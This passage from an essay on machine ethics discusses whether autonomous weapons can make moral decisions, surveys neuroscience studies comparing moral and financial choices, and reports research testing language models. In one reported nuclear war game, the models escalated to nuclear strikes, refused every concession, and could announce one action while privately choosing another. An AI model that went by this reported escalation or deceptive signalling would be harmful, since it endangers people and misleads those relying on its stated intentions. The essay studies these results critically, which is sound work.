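Still, people may not need a highest level. Suppose the officer gives a one-in-a-million probability to a theory on which any killing is infinitely wrong. The formula forbids her to fire on anyone, whatever is at stake, just as an infinite penalty for killing would. She might accept this, but she is more likely to conclude that something is wrong with the formula. She would be using her judgement about a case to correct the rule that was supposed to govern her judgements. She might also use a rule to correct a judgement, for example if she noticed that she was counting foreign deaths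 for less. A program that only maximises expected choiceworthiness can't do this, because it has no basis for rejecting its own formula. Samuel's program, the missile program and the paperclip machine all have this limitation.

That difference comes from how people designed those machines, and might not hold for every machine. An engineer could write software that treats its top rule as open to revision whenever the rule clashes with enough of its other judgements. Those judgements would come from its training, much as the officer's came from her upbringing and experience. She would be better placed than the software only if her starting points were better or she had more chances to find out that they were wrong, and neither is guaranteed. An officer brought up to think that foreign farmers hardly matter could question all her goals, make her judgements fit together, and still attack the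 house.

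## Must a moral decision-maker care, and act for the right reasons?

An officer who grew up thinking that foreign farmers hardly matter can reason without error and still attack the farmhouse, because she does not care about the people inside. Some philosophers think every machine has the same defect, so a weapon could pick the right target every time without making a moral decision. They disagree about what the weapon would be missing.

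### Temptation

Drew McDermott argues in *What Matters to a Machine?* (2011) that ethical behaviour is extremely hard to automate, because it requires "solving all of AI" and even that might not be enough. The extra difficulty comes from a distinction he drew in an earlier paper between ethical reasoners and ethical decision-makers.

An ethical reasoner works out what moral principles imply for a particular case. McDermott thinks the main difference between this and other reasoning is that it is very hard. The reasoner has to compare the case with similar ones, decide whether a vague rule applies, and settle conflicts between rules. Someone deciding whether the driver who brings ammunition to the launcher is a lawful target has to do all of this, and so does a tax lawyer deciding whether a racehorse is a business expense.

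An ethical decision-maker also has to know what an ethical conflict is, which for McDermott is a clash between self-interest and what ethics prescribes. A cold sentry guarding a prisoner who has a better coat might know that he must not take the coat and still want it. A program that concludes that taking the coat would be wrong leaves the coat alone, and connecting the program to robot arms would not give it a conflict.

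McDermott describes a fanciful situation in which a program seems to face such a clash, but he argues that this would not be a real ethical conflict. According to Anderson and Anderson's (2011) *Introduction* to the part of the book that contains his essay, he thinks people's dilemmas and regrets come from the "idiosyncratic architecture of the human brain", which is virtually impossible to automate.

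Suppose a drone can either fly home or be destroyed shielding a school bus from falling debris. Its designer has given it one score for its own survival and another for protecting civilians, and the second takes priority, so the drone shields the bus. Once the software has compared the scores, the survival score has no further effect. A human pilot who made the same choice would still want to live as she turned towards the bus, and if she flew home instead, she might regret it for years.

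The designer could add a variable that constantly biases the drone towards returning home, and another that changes its later behaviour if it abandons the bus. McDermott would presumably deny that this amounts to temptation and regret. But if real temptation depends on a peculiarity of the human brain, it is an odd requirement for moral choice. A being with a differently built brain might protect the bus for excellent reasons without ever being tempted to leave it.

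### Doing right without a struggle

Anderson and Anderson expect critics to say that few ethicists would accept McDermott's definition. In an ethical dilemma, a person is usually unsure which action is right, rather than knowing what is right and preferring to do something else. The drone crew at the farmhouse has this usual kind of dilemma. No one in the crew gains personally from firing or holding fire, so by McDermott's definition they face no ethical conflict.

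People can also know what is right and do it gladly. A woman who finds a wallet with £300 in it might take it to the police without thinking of keeping it. Aristotle ranked someone like her above a person who has to overcome a desire to do wrong. If every moral decision required temptation, hers would count as one only if she were greedy enough to want the money.

McDermott could reply that she knows what temptation is, because she has felt it on other occasions. This is a better requirement, but accepting it means giving up the claim that each moral decision contains a clash. It also doesn't separate morality from games, since a chess player may badly want to take a pawn she can see is a trap, and have to talk herself out of it.

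Temptation probably matters more to whether we praise someone for a decision than to whether the decision is moral. We admire the sentry for leaving the coat because we know it was hard for him. We would not admire a drone for sparing prisoners it had no wish to hurt, though the prisoners might still prefer the drone.

### A weapon that always chose correctly

Purves and colleagues, who argued that no set of rules can capture moral judgement, have a second, independent objection. They argue that even if a weapon always chose as a good soldier would, using it would still be wrong, because the weapon would not be *acting for the right reason*, which means doing the right thing because of the considerations that make it right.

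Motives can change what an act is. *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki, 2021) repeats an example that Purves and colleagues borrowed from two other philosophers. A man who gives Mary flowers to cheer her up is being generous, but if he does it to make her boyfriend jealous, he is being spiteful.

Purves and colleagues apply this to war by imagining two soldiers. Both fight for a country defending itself against invasion, and both obey the rules of distinction and proportionality.

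- The racist soldier joins up because he hates the enemy's race, and he kills many enemy soldiers out of that hatred.
- The sociopathic soldier hates nobody and takes no pleasure in killing. He may have enlisted because he loves following orders. That an act would harm someone simply doesn't strike him as a reason against it.

Purves and colleagues think it would be wrong to send to war a racist, who acts for the wrong reasons, or a sociopath, who acts for no moral reasons at all. The sociopath matters more to their argument because a weapon, like him, is unmoved by the harm it does.

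They rely on two common accounts of what it is to act for a reason. On the first, associated with Donald Davidson and also used by Misselhorn, the agent acts from a desire and a belief. On the second, the agent takes some fact to count in favour of the act. T. M. Scanlon thinks of this as something like a belief, while Mark Schroeder thinks of it more as the fact striking the agent as important. Both accounts require mental states. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, add that these states probably require consciousness, in which case a weapon without it could not act for reasons.

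That last step is open to doubt. Dennett was willing to credit Deep Blue with simple beliefs and desires, and Madock (2024) says in a note in *Robot warfare* that machines do have reasons for what they do, although the reasons are hard to find out and not like ours. But the objection can still stand if machines have reasons. The missile program had a reason, in Madock's sense, to send both interceptors to missile A, because this gave the lowest expected loss. If defending against A was right, it was right because people would otherwise have died, and the program had no access to that fact.

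The example of the racist soldier is a less reliable guide than it seems. Many people would object to sending him because they expect him to shoot a prisoner eventually, and it is hard to set that expectation aside even though he obeys the rules in the example. If he has instead retired after thirty years without harming anyone he shouldn't have, the remaining objection is mostly a judgement about him, that he was a bad man who did what the law allowed. It isn't clear how to apply that judgement to a weapon, which isn't a person.

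The sociopath's case is also troubling in a different way, which Purves and colleagues compare to a point by the philosopher Bernard Williams. In Williams's example, a traveller called Jim comes to a village where soldiers are about to shoot twenty people. Their captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim shoots the twentieth. Williams thought Jim should probably do it, but he objected to utilitarianism because it makes the answer obvious, when anyone who understood what he was doing would find the shooting terrible. A sociopath in Jim's place would shoot the man without finding it difficult.

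Purves and colleagues think that their objection always counts as a serious reason against armies using autonomous weapons, but that other reasons can outweigh it, for example if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

An ordinary landmine kills whoever steps on it, but an improved one might recognise a child and not go off. Purves and colleagues concede that their objection applies only to the improved mine, because only that one chooses whom to kill. They answer that its ability to spare civilians also counts in its favour and must be weighed against the objection. That gives the sensible result, which is to favour the improved mine, but since hardly anyone would hesitate between the two, the objection seems to carry little weight.

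### Whether a soldier's reasons matter

In *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (2024), James Simpson (not the Thomas Simpson who wrote about move 37) argues that we have very good reason to think the objection is unsound, meaning that one of its premises is false or its conclusion doesn't follow. This is a stronger criticism than saying that something else outweighs the objection.

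Dombrovszki disputes the premise that soldiers have to act for the right reasons. Just war theory, the tradition of thought about when and how people may fight, traditionally requires a right intention of the leaders who take a country to war. Purves and colleagues extend this requirement to every soldier who decides to kill. Dombrovszki replies that in an army's chain of command, commanders are responsible for what their soldiers do, so it may be enough for commanders to give their orders with the right intention.

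Purves and colleagues had already considered a similar reply, and answered that we care about a police officer's motives even when she is on duty. Suppose she stops a speeding driver because she dislikes his religion. He still seems to have a complaint even though he was speeding, but it is strong mainly because we assume that she lets other speeding drivers go. If she stops everyone who speeds and just enjoys it more when the driver belongs to that religion, he has much less to complain about. The racist soldier who obeys every rule is more like the officer who stops everyone.

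Dombrovszki also says that the likeness between a weapon and a sociopath is "not a bug, but a feature", since armies want machines that follow directions precisely and have no moral sense to interfere. But wanting such machines doesn't make them acceptable. Armies already include some sociopaths because they are hard to screen out. A general who deliberately recruited thousands of them would also be getting what he wanted, yet Purves and colleagues think that policy would be wrong.

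Dombrovszki's main complaint is a double standard. A driverless car may also have to choose whom to hit, and it has no better motives than a weapon, yet philosophers mostly look forward to driverless cars. Purves and colleagues offer two differences: driverless cars are built to make travel safer, and they would make lethal decisions only rarely. Dombrovszki answers that enemy soldiers are legitimate targets, so a fair comparison should count only the civilians each machine kills by accident, which makes the gap in frequency much smaller. But the objection is about the reasons behind every decision to kill, including lawful ones, so counting only accidental deaths doesn't answer it. Purves and colleagues are in any case willing to accept that no autonomous machines, including cars, should make such decisions.

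Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, accepts that motives matter and argues that they are a reason to send an autonomous weapon instead of a human soldier. Real soldiers may be likely to act for the right reasons, but nobody can guarantee that they will, whereas a weapon that cannot act for reasons cannot act for the wrong ones. Judged by motive, only ideal soldiers, who could be relied on to act well, would be preferable to the weapon, and even then the weapon might be the better choice because of the lives it could save.

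How convincing this is depends on how having no motive compares morally with having a good or bad one. Suppose 90 out of 100 soldiers would kill only for the right reasons and the other 10 out of hatred. Replacing them all with autonomous weapons removes 90 good motives and 10 bad ones. On a simple tally, this is an improvement only if each bad motive counts for more than nine good ones. Young could say that good motives earn no credit and that we ask only that soldiers not kill out of hatred. But then, as far as motives go, he should apparently also prefer an army of law-abiding sociopaths who love following orders, and the argument by Purves and colleagues depends on people finding that unacceptable.

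### What a life is worth

Two of the original three critics later returned to the problem with Michael Skerker. They concede that the right-reasons objection "cuts both ways", because it would be a reason to welcome robots if most soldiers killed from evil motives. They therefore look for an objection that does not depend on soldiers' actual motives.

They start from the question of why soldiers may kill one another at all. Their argument runs as follows:

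1. People normally have a right not to be killed.
2. By enlisting, a soldier gives up part of this right. Enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war may now target him, and he may target them. He gives up nothing to anyone else, so a terrorist who shoots him still wrongs him.
3. Someone can give such a permission only to a being that is capable of having duties, which requires appreciating the value of human life.
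4. A weapon cannot appreciate this, so no soldier can have given it permission to target him.
5. An enemy officer cannot pass her own permission on to it. An accountant may read a client's financial papers, but that doesn't entitle him to send them to another firm.

An officer who sends an autonomous weapon after enemy soldiers therefore wrongs them, even if it attacks only people she could lawfully have shot herself. An ordinary missile doesn't raise this problem, because the person who fires it chooses the target.

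The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. Skerker and colleagues grant that a future weapon might behave exactly as a responsible soldier would, recognising a surrender and turning down a shot that would kill too many civilians. They don't take this as proof of moral understanding, since the weapon could achieve a better record than soldiers just by never mistaking a camera for a gun or reacting too late. They think it could not recognise that moral rules differ in kind from the rules of a game, or from rules for matching shirts and ties. Arkin's governor fits this description, because it blocks an attack on a hospital in much the way a chess program excludes an illegal move.

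Skerker and colleagues argue that people learn what a life is worth from their own experience. Children know that people die before they can feel that their grandparents will die and that they will die themselves. People also choose projects, work at them, and are hurt when they fail. These experiences let them see that other people's lives matter to them in the same way. Skerker and colleagues cannot conceive of a weapon that fears death or enjoys being alive, so they put it in a worse position than the sociopath, who at least values his own life.

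This condition may be too strict about where understanding has to come from. A medic who is so depressed that she doesn't care whether she lives can still run through gunfire to reach a wounded man, because she sees that his life matters to him. Skerker and colleagues could answer that she remembers what it was like to value her own life. That is plausible, but the condition would then be about her past, and anyone defending it would have to explain why no other way of learning about people could lead to the same understanding.

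Moving from motives to capacities also changes which cases the objection covers. All four of the following obey the rules of war:

| Who kills | Acts for moral reasons | Could act for them | Right-reasons objection applies | Permission objection applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientious soldier | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Racist soldier | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sociopathic soldier | No | No | Yes | Yes |
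| Autonomous weapon | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Skerker and colleagues accept that what matters is the capacity to act for moral reasons, whether or not it is exercised. Their argument therefore no longer counts against the racist soldier, unless hatred has destroyed his ability to see his enemies as people. But it also implies that an enemy soldier has a complaint if a machine shoots him, and none if a man who despises him does so with less care.

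The soldiers have not literally agreed to this bargain. Skerker and colleagues say we can "model" them as agreeing, because both armies need the bargain to do their jobs. A soldier thinking about his own survival might well prefer an enemy weapon that never shoots the wounded to a frightened recruit who sometimes does. Skerker and colleagues would answer that his preference makes no difference, because a weapon is the wrong kind of thing to receive a permission. Their argument therefore depends less on the bargain than it seems to.

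They present the result mainly as an explanation of why many people find killing by robot grotesque. They leave open whether it outweighs the benefits, and mention that one of the three would not mind death by robot more than death by terrorist.

### Having a life behind one's words

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, also thinks a machine would need a life of its own, but he starts from the question of what makes moral advice worth taking. He draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita and compares three people who take advice.

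Adam's father is in a coma. If the doctors stop treating him, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If they do everything they can, he will probably live another ten years in poorer health. Adam loves his father and doesn't know what to do. He consults an app that very accurately reproduces what a panel of ethicists would advise, follows its suggestion, and sleeps well. Brian uses an app to work out the cost of a mortgage. Charles, whose car is making a strange noise, does what a good mechanic tells him.

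Brian and Charles have behaved sensibly, but Sparrow thinks Adam has hardly thought at all. If the mechanic is wrong, Charles can tell himself that he acted on the best information he had. Adam can't take the same comfort, because any remorse he feels will be about his own decision. Sparrow concludes that anyone could in principle solve a practical problem for someone else, but a moral problem belongs to a particular person.

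Chess is like the mortgage example, because a player studying an old game can take the best move from a program, and the move is no worse for coming from a machine that has never lost anything it cared about. It is also still the best move if the player finds it while tired or showing off. Gaita holds that moral thinking is different, because sentimentality about a dying father is itself a way of getting things wrong, whereas tiredness is only a possible cause of mistakes in arithmetic.

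The value of moral advice also depends on who gives it. Someone who has had to make Adam's decision may help him with a remark that would be banal as a printed slogan. Gaita describes such a person as standing behind her words, and Sparrow thinks her face, her voice and what she has lived through all contribute to their force. A machine has none of these, so it could help Adam only as a book could, by explaining a theory or suggesting another way to look at his choice.

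For the same reason, Sparrow denies that a machine's decisions are moral decisions *for the machine*. Guilt could not blight its life, and forgiveness could not transform it. If it announced that it felt remorse, no further output could settle whether it did. (Sparrow thinks that the people who design or use the machine are the ones who face the moral question.)

His examples show that Adam can't escape his decision by handing it to an app, but they are less convincing about the value of the app's advice. Adam's fault may just be that he stopped thinking. If he had argued with the app, and it had reminded him that his father always wanted to be useful to strangers, he might have thought more deeply than he would have alone. Good moral advice doesn't always come from experience. A six-year-old who asks her father why he never visits his brother in hospital has little experience of life, but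 her question may still make him realise that he should go.

### A machine that did care

If a machine needs consciousness, or the capacity to care, to make moral decisions, engineers might one day supply it. Jenkins and Purves (2016) argue in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* that this would replace one problem with another. A machine that is not conscious may lack capacities that people rely on in moral decisions, such as empathy. A conscious machine might have them, but it might then matter morally in its own right, and people would have created it to do their bidding. Either way, Jenkins and Purves expect it to be very difficult to program machines to make moral decisions reliably.

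Madock reaches a similar problem by starting from the demand that someone be held responsible for a weapon's crimes. He argues that the machine itself could be responsible only if it could reason morally at a human level, and that any machine that could do so would deserve the same consideration as a person. Armies want autonomous weapons largely because they can send them into danger without owing them anything. A machine that could rightly be held responsible would be no more expendable than a soldier, so armies would have little reason to build it.

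Madock moves quickly from moral reasoning to moral standing. A dog can't reason morally, but it can suffer, and most people think that is enough to make cruelty to it wrong. Conversely, a machine might reason well about right and wrong but feel nothing. Skerker and colleagues rule out such a machine, because they think it would have to fear death and value its own projects before it could understand why killing is serious. If they are right, the only machines that could permissibly decide to kill would be ones that it would be wrong to treat as weapons.

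### Why nobody asks a chess program for its reasons

Deep Blue had at most a simple desire to win, and nobody has called for a ban on chess programs for that reason. We ask hardly anything more of human players, so this isn't a special allowance for machines. If a man took up chess only to humiliate people of a nationality he hates, he would be unpleasant to play against, but his checkmates would count and other players could learn from them.

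Motives can matter in a game when the players are more than opponents. If a father plays chess with his daughter every Sunday only so that the neighbours will think well of him, she will be hurt to find out, even though he made the same moves a loving father would have. Outside games, we often don't require a motive. A driver whose life is saved by an airbag, for example, doesn't mind that it has no concern for her.

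So killing seems to be different in some way. Two cases can test whether the difference lies in the reasoning. In both, a drone chooses whether to attack a rocket launcher, which is unmanned in the first case and has a crew of two enemy soldiers in the second. Both launchers are lawful targets, and the drone's software gives no weight to enemy soldiers' lives, so it goes through the same steps and attacks both times. Purves and colleagues would object to the drone only in the second case.

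They could say that this proves their point, because a decent soldier would have more to consider when there were two men on the launcher. That would be a difference in the reasoning, but a designer could add it by giving the crew's lives a weight, so that the drone holds fire whenever it can achieve as much by waiting until they leave. The drone would then reason differently in the two versions, as the soldier does, and Purves and colleagues would still object when it killed the crew. Skerker and colleagues similarly argue that a human and a machine would not be performing the same action even if they accepted the same number of civilian deaths and attacked on the basis of the same calculation. Adding a step to the calculation would not satisfy them, because their demand is about who does the calculating.

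The chess program fails to meet that demand as completely as the weapon does. It doesn't understand what winning means to anyone, and it can't regret a bad move. We object to this lack only when the machine kills people.

Madock's own argument against the right-reasons objection supports this reading, although he made it for a different purpose. He imagines countries agreeing to settle their wars with robots alone, in a zone without civilians, and to respect the result. Nobody is hurt. He argues that such a war would still be wrong under the objection, because the robots would have no better reasons than before, and that this is absurd. But Purves and colleagues require the right reasons only for decisions about life and death, and robots that shoot only at one another don't make such decisions. Madock compares his war to a duel between champions. If both sides accepted the rules and agreed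 on what counts as winning, it would be very close to a game, and the robots wouldn't need to care about anything.

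## Do people and current AI models treat moral choices differently from strategic ones?

Philosophers who compare a weapon with a good soldier usually assume that the soldier thinks about killing differently from how he would think about chess. Psychologists and neuroscientists have tested whether people think differently about moral choices than about other choices, with mixed results. Researchers have also begun to test language models, sometimes by putting them in charge of imaginary countries with nuclear weapons.

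### Weighing lives and pricing pain

Shenhav and Greene (2010), in *Moral Judgments Recruit Domain-General Valuation Mechanisms*, scanned 34 people's brains while they made imaginary rescue decisions. Each time, they could save one life for certain or try to save several with no guarantee of success. For example, an attempt with a 40% chance of saving five people would save two on average, one more than the certain option. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low behind the forehead, tracked this average, which the researchers called the "expected moral value". Other regions tracked the number of lives and the odds separately.

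People and other animals use the same circuits for choices about food and money, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Major moral decisions use general-purpose brain circuits to manage uncertainty* (2010). Greene thought the results suggested that President Truman used the same basic mechanisms to decide to use nuclear weapons against Japan that people use to decide whether a car warranty is worth buying.

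The task made this result likely, though. Both options were rescues, so nobody had to harm anyone to save the larger number. People only had to multiply a value by a probability, as the missile program does, and even a firm believer in side constraints would make the same calculation. *Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences* describes a harder choice, in which saving more people could mean killing someone. Some of the brain activity involved in comparing the options was no stronger than when people compared sums of money. But the value people placed on the person who might die correlated with activity in other regions, including one above the right ear that earlier studies had linked to empathy and reluctance to harm.

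People will also put a price on pain. In *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014) had volunteers trade money for electric shocks. Oxford University's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others* describes the experiment, which used 80 pairs of strangers. One member of each pair, the decider, sat alone at a computer and made 150 to 160 choices, such as whether to take 7 shocks for £10 or 10 shocks for £15. The decider always got the money, but half the time the shocks were for the other person. At the end the researchers carried out one of the choices, and they kept all the choices secret so that deciders wouldn't worry about their reputations.

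On average, deciders gave up 20p per shock to spare themselves and 40p to spare a stranger. They wanted 30p for each extra shock to themselves and 50p for each extra shock to the stranger. Someone with these prices who was offered 40p per extra shock would accept if she received the shocks and refuse if the stranger did.

According to *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, the mathematical model that best fitted these choices had separate weights for the decider's own pain and the other person's. This looks a lot like the designer's score for the drone crew, value − w × harm, with a larger w for strangers. This evidence suggests that moral concern changes the numbers in the calculation but not the method.

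But the task allowed only one kind of answer. A decider who thought it simply wrong to hurt people for money would have turned down every offer, and the model would have recorded her as someone with a very high price. (The maximum was £20 for 20 shocks, so nobody had to find out whether she would refuse a million.)

Deciders also took longer when someone else would get the shocks, and the most altruistic took longest. Crockett and colleagues think this is consistent with deliberation. They might be right, but chess players also slow down in difficult positions, so slowness isn't a sign of specifically moral thought.

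The volunteers' concern for others was also limited. When they could give some of their winnings to charity, they gave 20% on average. *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making* (2017) confirmed that people will forgo money to spare others pain, but found them unwilling to be hurt for someone else's benefit. A single weight for other people's welfare can't explain all of these results. Either people use several weights, or they distinguish between harming someone and failing to help, as Nozick did.

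### Values that people refuse to sell

Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012), in *The price of your soul*, looked for values that people would not trade at all. They tested 43 adults, 32 of them in a brain scanner, with 62 pairs of opposite statements. The statements ranged from trivial ones, such as "You are a Pepsi drinker", to serious ones, such as "You are willing to kill an innocent human being".

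The volunteers first read the statements one at a time, then chose the one in each pair that was true of them. They did not learn that they could sell their answers until they had left the scanner. For each answer, they could name a price from $1 to $100 or refuse to sell. A roll of two ten-sided dice then set an offer. If the offer was higher than the price, the volunteer received that amount and had to sign a document stating the opposite of the chosen statement. A believer who sold "You believe in God" would sign a statement that he did not believe in God.

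On average, volunteers offered to sell 59% of their answers, though one person offered only 8%. They most often refused to sell answers about human life, especially children's lives. In a survey 6 to 14 months later, volunteers said they had decided by right and wrong for 73% of the answers they had refused to sell, compared with 28% of those they had put a price on.

The scans seemed consistent with this. When volunteers read statements that they would later refuse to sell, two areas on the left side of the brain were more active. Earlier studies had linked one to judging right and wrong and the other, the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, to retrieving rules. Statements they would later sell produced more activity in areas linked to costs and benefits. Berns and colleagues concluded that people process sacred values by retrieving rules rather than by weighing costs and benefits.

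That may be right, but the auction is weaker evidence than the title suggests. Signing the document didn't commit anyone to anything. Participants were also paid the average over all the statements, so selling one more for $50 would have added only about 80 cents. Someone who turns down 80 cents to sign a paper saying he would kill an innocent person may still have a price. Berns and colleagues reply that few people asked for amounts near $100, so a higher limit would probably not have changed much. They had also expected the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region that tracked expected lives in the rescue study, to be more active for values with a price, but it wasn't.

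A later study, *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, asked supporters of an Al Qaeda associate to rate how willing they were to fight and die for various causes. Their ratings averaged 6.6 out of 7 for sacred values and 3.8 for other values. They also answered faster for sacred values, and areas at the front and side of the brain were less active. One of these areas, the inferior frontal gyrus, covers much of the region that was more active for sacred values in the auction study. The tasks were very different, so the two results don't necessarily contradict each other, but they suggest different explanations. Perhaps these people were declining to deliberate more than they were looking up a rule. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a review of this field, leans towards that reading, but warns that the evidence comes from people whom researchers selected for their extreme views.

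The psychologist Philip Tetlock has a theory of why people refuse even to consider some trades. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a community treats as infinitely important, so that nobody may compare it with ordinary goods. A *taboo trade-off* sets such a value against something like money. A *tragic trade-off* sets two sacred values against each other, as when a doctor can save only one of two patients.

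In one experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, described on the blog Overcoming Bias, 228 people read a story about a hospital director deciding whether to pay for a five-year-old boy's liver transplant. In some of the eight versions, the boy's life competed with another sacred value, and in others with a secular one. In this experiment and another with political activists, people responded to taboo trade-offs with moral outrage and with "moral cleansing", the researchers' term for doing something to reaffirm the threatened value.

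The theory also predicts that people will be angrier with a decision-maker who thinks longer about a taboo trade-off, even if he makes the right choice. Tetlock and colleagues write, "To compare is to destroy." In chess, a player can spend half an hour considering whether to give up her queen for a pawn, and nobody thinks less of her if she decides against it. But a father who spent half an hour considering whether to sell his daughter would already have done something wrong. If so, an optimiser that scores every option has a fault whichever option it picks.

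People also sometimes avoid using accurate information when making moral judgments, whereas a draughts program has no reason to ignore an accurate fact about the board. In two other experiments, people who cared strongly about racial equality were the least likely to use statistics about race when judging a case, and the angriest with people who did. Tetlock and colleagues compare this to courts excluding some evidence that would help them reach the right verdict.

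This refusal is often less firm than it sounds. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as a routine or tragic one. Robert sounds monstrous if he says he turned down the transplant to save a million dollars, but less so if he says the money will save other children. Armies do something similar when they describe a strike on a village as a choice between the villagers' lives and their own soldiers' lives. The new description may be more accurate or only make the choice easier to accept.

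### Why the scans cannot settle it

Even if moral and financial choices always used the same brain regions, the reasoning could differ. A scanner measures changes in blood flow, not thoughts. The auction study measured those changes in blocks of about 3 by 3 by 3.5 millimetres, each containing hundreds of thousands of nerve cells, and two groups of cells in the same block could do quite different jobs.

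Even if the same brain cells compared lives in one case and car warranties in the other, we would learn only how the brain compares values once it has them, not how it arrived at them or whether anything had already ruled out some of the options. Similarly, the air-defence program and the dice game share every step of their arithmetic, but we couldn't determine from that arithmetic whether the people in the flats should count for 2 or for 6.

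Activity in different brain regions isn't reliable evidence of different reasoning either. Berns and colleagues inferred that their volunteers were retrieving rules because other researchers had found the same region active when people retrieve rules. One of those earlier studies used road signs. If refusing to disown one's belief in God and remembering what a road sign means both depend on this region, then it is general-purpose too. A chess player trying to remember whether she can still castle may well use it. At most, the scans distinguish following a rule from weighing costs and benefits, and people do both in games as well as in moral choices.

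### Three AI models in a nuclear crisis

Language models are in some ways easier to test than people, because researchers can give them the same choice repeatedly and read what they write as they decide. In 2023, Alexander Pan and colleagues published MACHIAVELLI, an early benchmark (a standard test) made up of 134 text adventure games with scenes labeled for harms such as deception. They found some tension between scoring points and behaving ethically, and could reduce the harm by instructing language models to act morally. The models they tested are now several generations old.

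*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gave more recent models a much bigger problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each played the leader of a nuclear-armed country in a crisis with a rival. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. All three companies have released newer models since.

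On each turn, both players went through three phases without seeing what the other was doing:

1. *Reflection.* The model assessed the situation, its own abilities and how far it could trust its opponent.
2. *Forecast.* It predicted the opponent's next action and gave its reasons.
3. *Decision.* It announced what it intended to do, then privately chose what it would actually do. The two did not have to match.

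The models chose from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne took the idea from Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist. The models saw a description of each option but not its numerical value. For example, "Limited Nuclear Use", a tactical strike on a military target, was worth 450, and all-out war was worth 1,000. Whoever chose the higher option gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. The game also simulated accidents by giving each nuclear-level action a 5–15% chance of moving one to three steps further up the ladder. Only the model that chose the action would know that the extra escalation was not deliberate.

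At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of them reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. The exception to the first figure was a game between two copies of GPT-5.2, which went on for 40 turns without getting past nuclear signalling. The models differed a good deal:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached strategic threats or beyond |
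|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% of games | 64% of games |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% of games | 36% of games |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% of games | 29% of games |

The wins don't include games a model played against itself. The percentages include accidents, so if a model only threatened to use nuclear weapons and the simulation raised its action one step, that counted as using them. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme but an accident escalated it.

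Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender. In more than 600 choices, no model picked any of them, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was returning its forces to where they had been before the crisis, which accounted for 7% of choices. Withdrawing an army that has advanced 50 kilometres is arguably a concession, so the result depends partly on how Payne defined the term. Still, it is striking that no model offered even a small concession to stop a nuclear war.

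### What the models wrote

Claude and Gemini mostly discussed nuclear weapons as tools and wrote little about the people who would die. Claude wrote that using a few would show that "conventional defeat will not be accepted passively". Gemini threatened its opponent's cities and added that "we either win together or perish together".

GPT-5.2 was different in the games without a deadline. It held back even while losing, and it lost all four that it played against the other models. In another of these games, against a copy of itself, it wrote that it wanted to preserve its credibility as an ally while "keeping nuclear thresholds distant". With a deadline, it became much more aggressive, and its typical highest step on the ladder rose from 175 to 900.

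Even then, GPT-5.2 tried to limit the damage. On turn 19 of a 20-turn game against Gemini, it chose several tactical strikes and described them as "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater". An accident then turned the strikes into a full nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. In another game, GPT-5.2 chose a strategic nuclear threat, which the ladder describes as targeting major cities and demanding surrender. Payne is therefore too generous in concluding that GPT-5.2 was always trying to be a moral actor and, unlike Gemini, never threatened civilians.

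Payne suspects that the restraint came from training with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they like. If so, this training gave GPT-5.2 a reluctance that enough pressure could overcome, which is more like a large w than a cap in the drone crew's table. Payne can't confirm the source of the restraint without access to OpenAI's training methods. The games with deadlines also had more desperate storylines, so the deadline may not be what changed the model's behaviour.

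### What the rules rewarded

This simulation largely made killing millions of people a move like any other, so its results are weak evidence that the models treat it that way in general. Territory went to whoever escalated further, and deaths did not affect the score. The rules also gave players a reason to start using nuclear weapons, because threats of strategic attack had little effect on territory until someone had used a tactical nuclear weapon.

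The stories pushed the same way. In one, three allies would reconsider their alliances if the leader backed down. In the game where Gemini chose all-out war, the enemy was about to launch a surprise attack, whichever side struck first would probably survive, and the instructions included the line "Success requires decisive nuclear action". A person who read those instructions before a board game would probably strike first too, and wouldn't feel guilty about it.

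Payne did not test any people, so the simulation can't show whether the models are more warlike than human players. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier war game about the United States and China, without nuclear options, in which language models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. This suggests that the rules of the game don't fully explain the difference between models and people.

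The games GPT-5.2 lost are the best evidence that something other than winning influenced one of the models. A program that only maximised its chance of winning would not keep choosing restraint after detecting that its opponent was taking advantage of it. But bad forecasting could explain some of this, since GPT-5.2 regularly predicted that its opponents would act less aggressively than they did.

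Payne also offers a rough comparison between moral and purely strategic choices. In an earlier study, he and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had models play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, the kind of game Ullmann-Margalit's two gunners face, but for points. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it ruined them, Gemini exploited anyone who cooperated, and Claude was flexible. Payne finds striking parallels with how their successors behaved in the nuclear crises. If models behave similarly whether points or cities are at stake, they may not treat strategic and moral choices very differently. But both the models and the games had changed between the studies, so a better test would keep the payoffs identical and change only what they stood for.

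### Nuclear advice, 380,000 times

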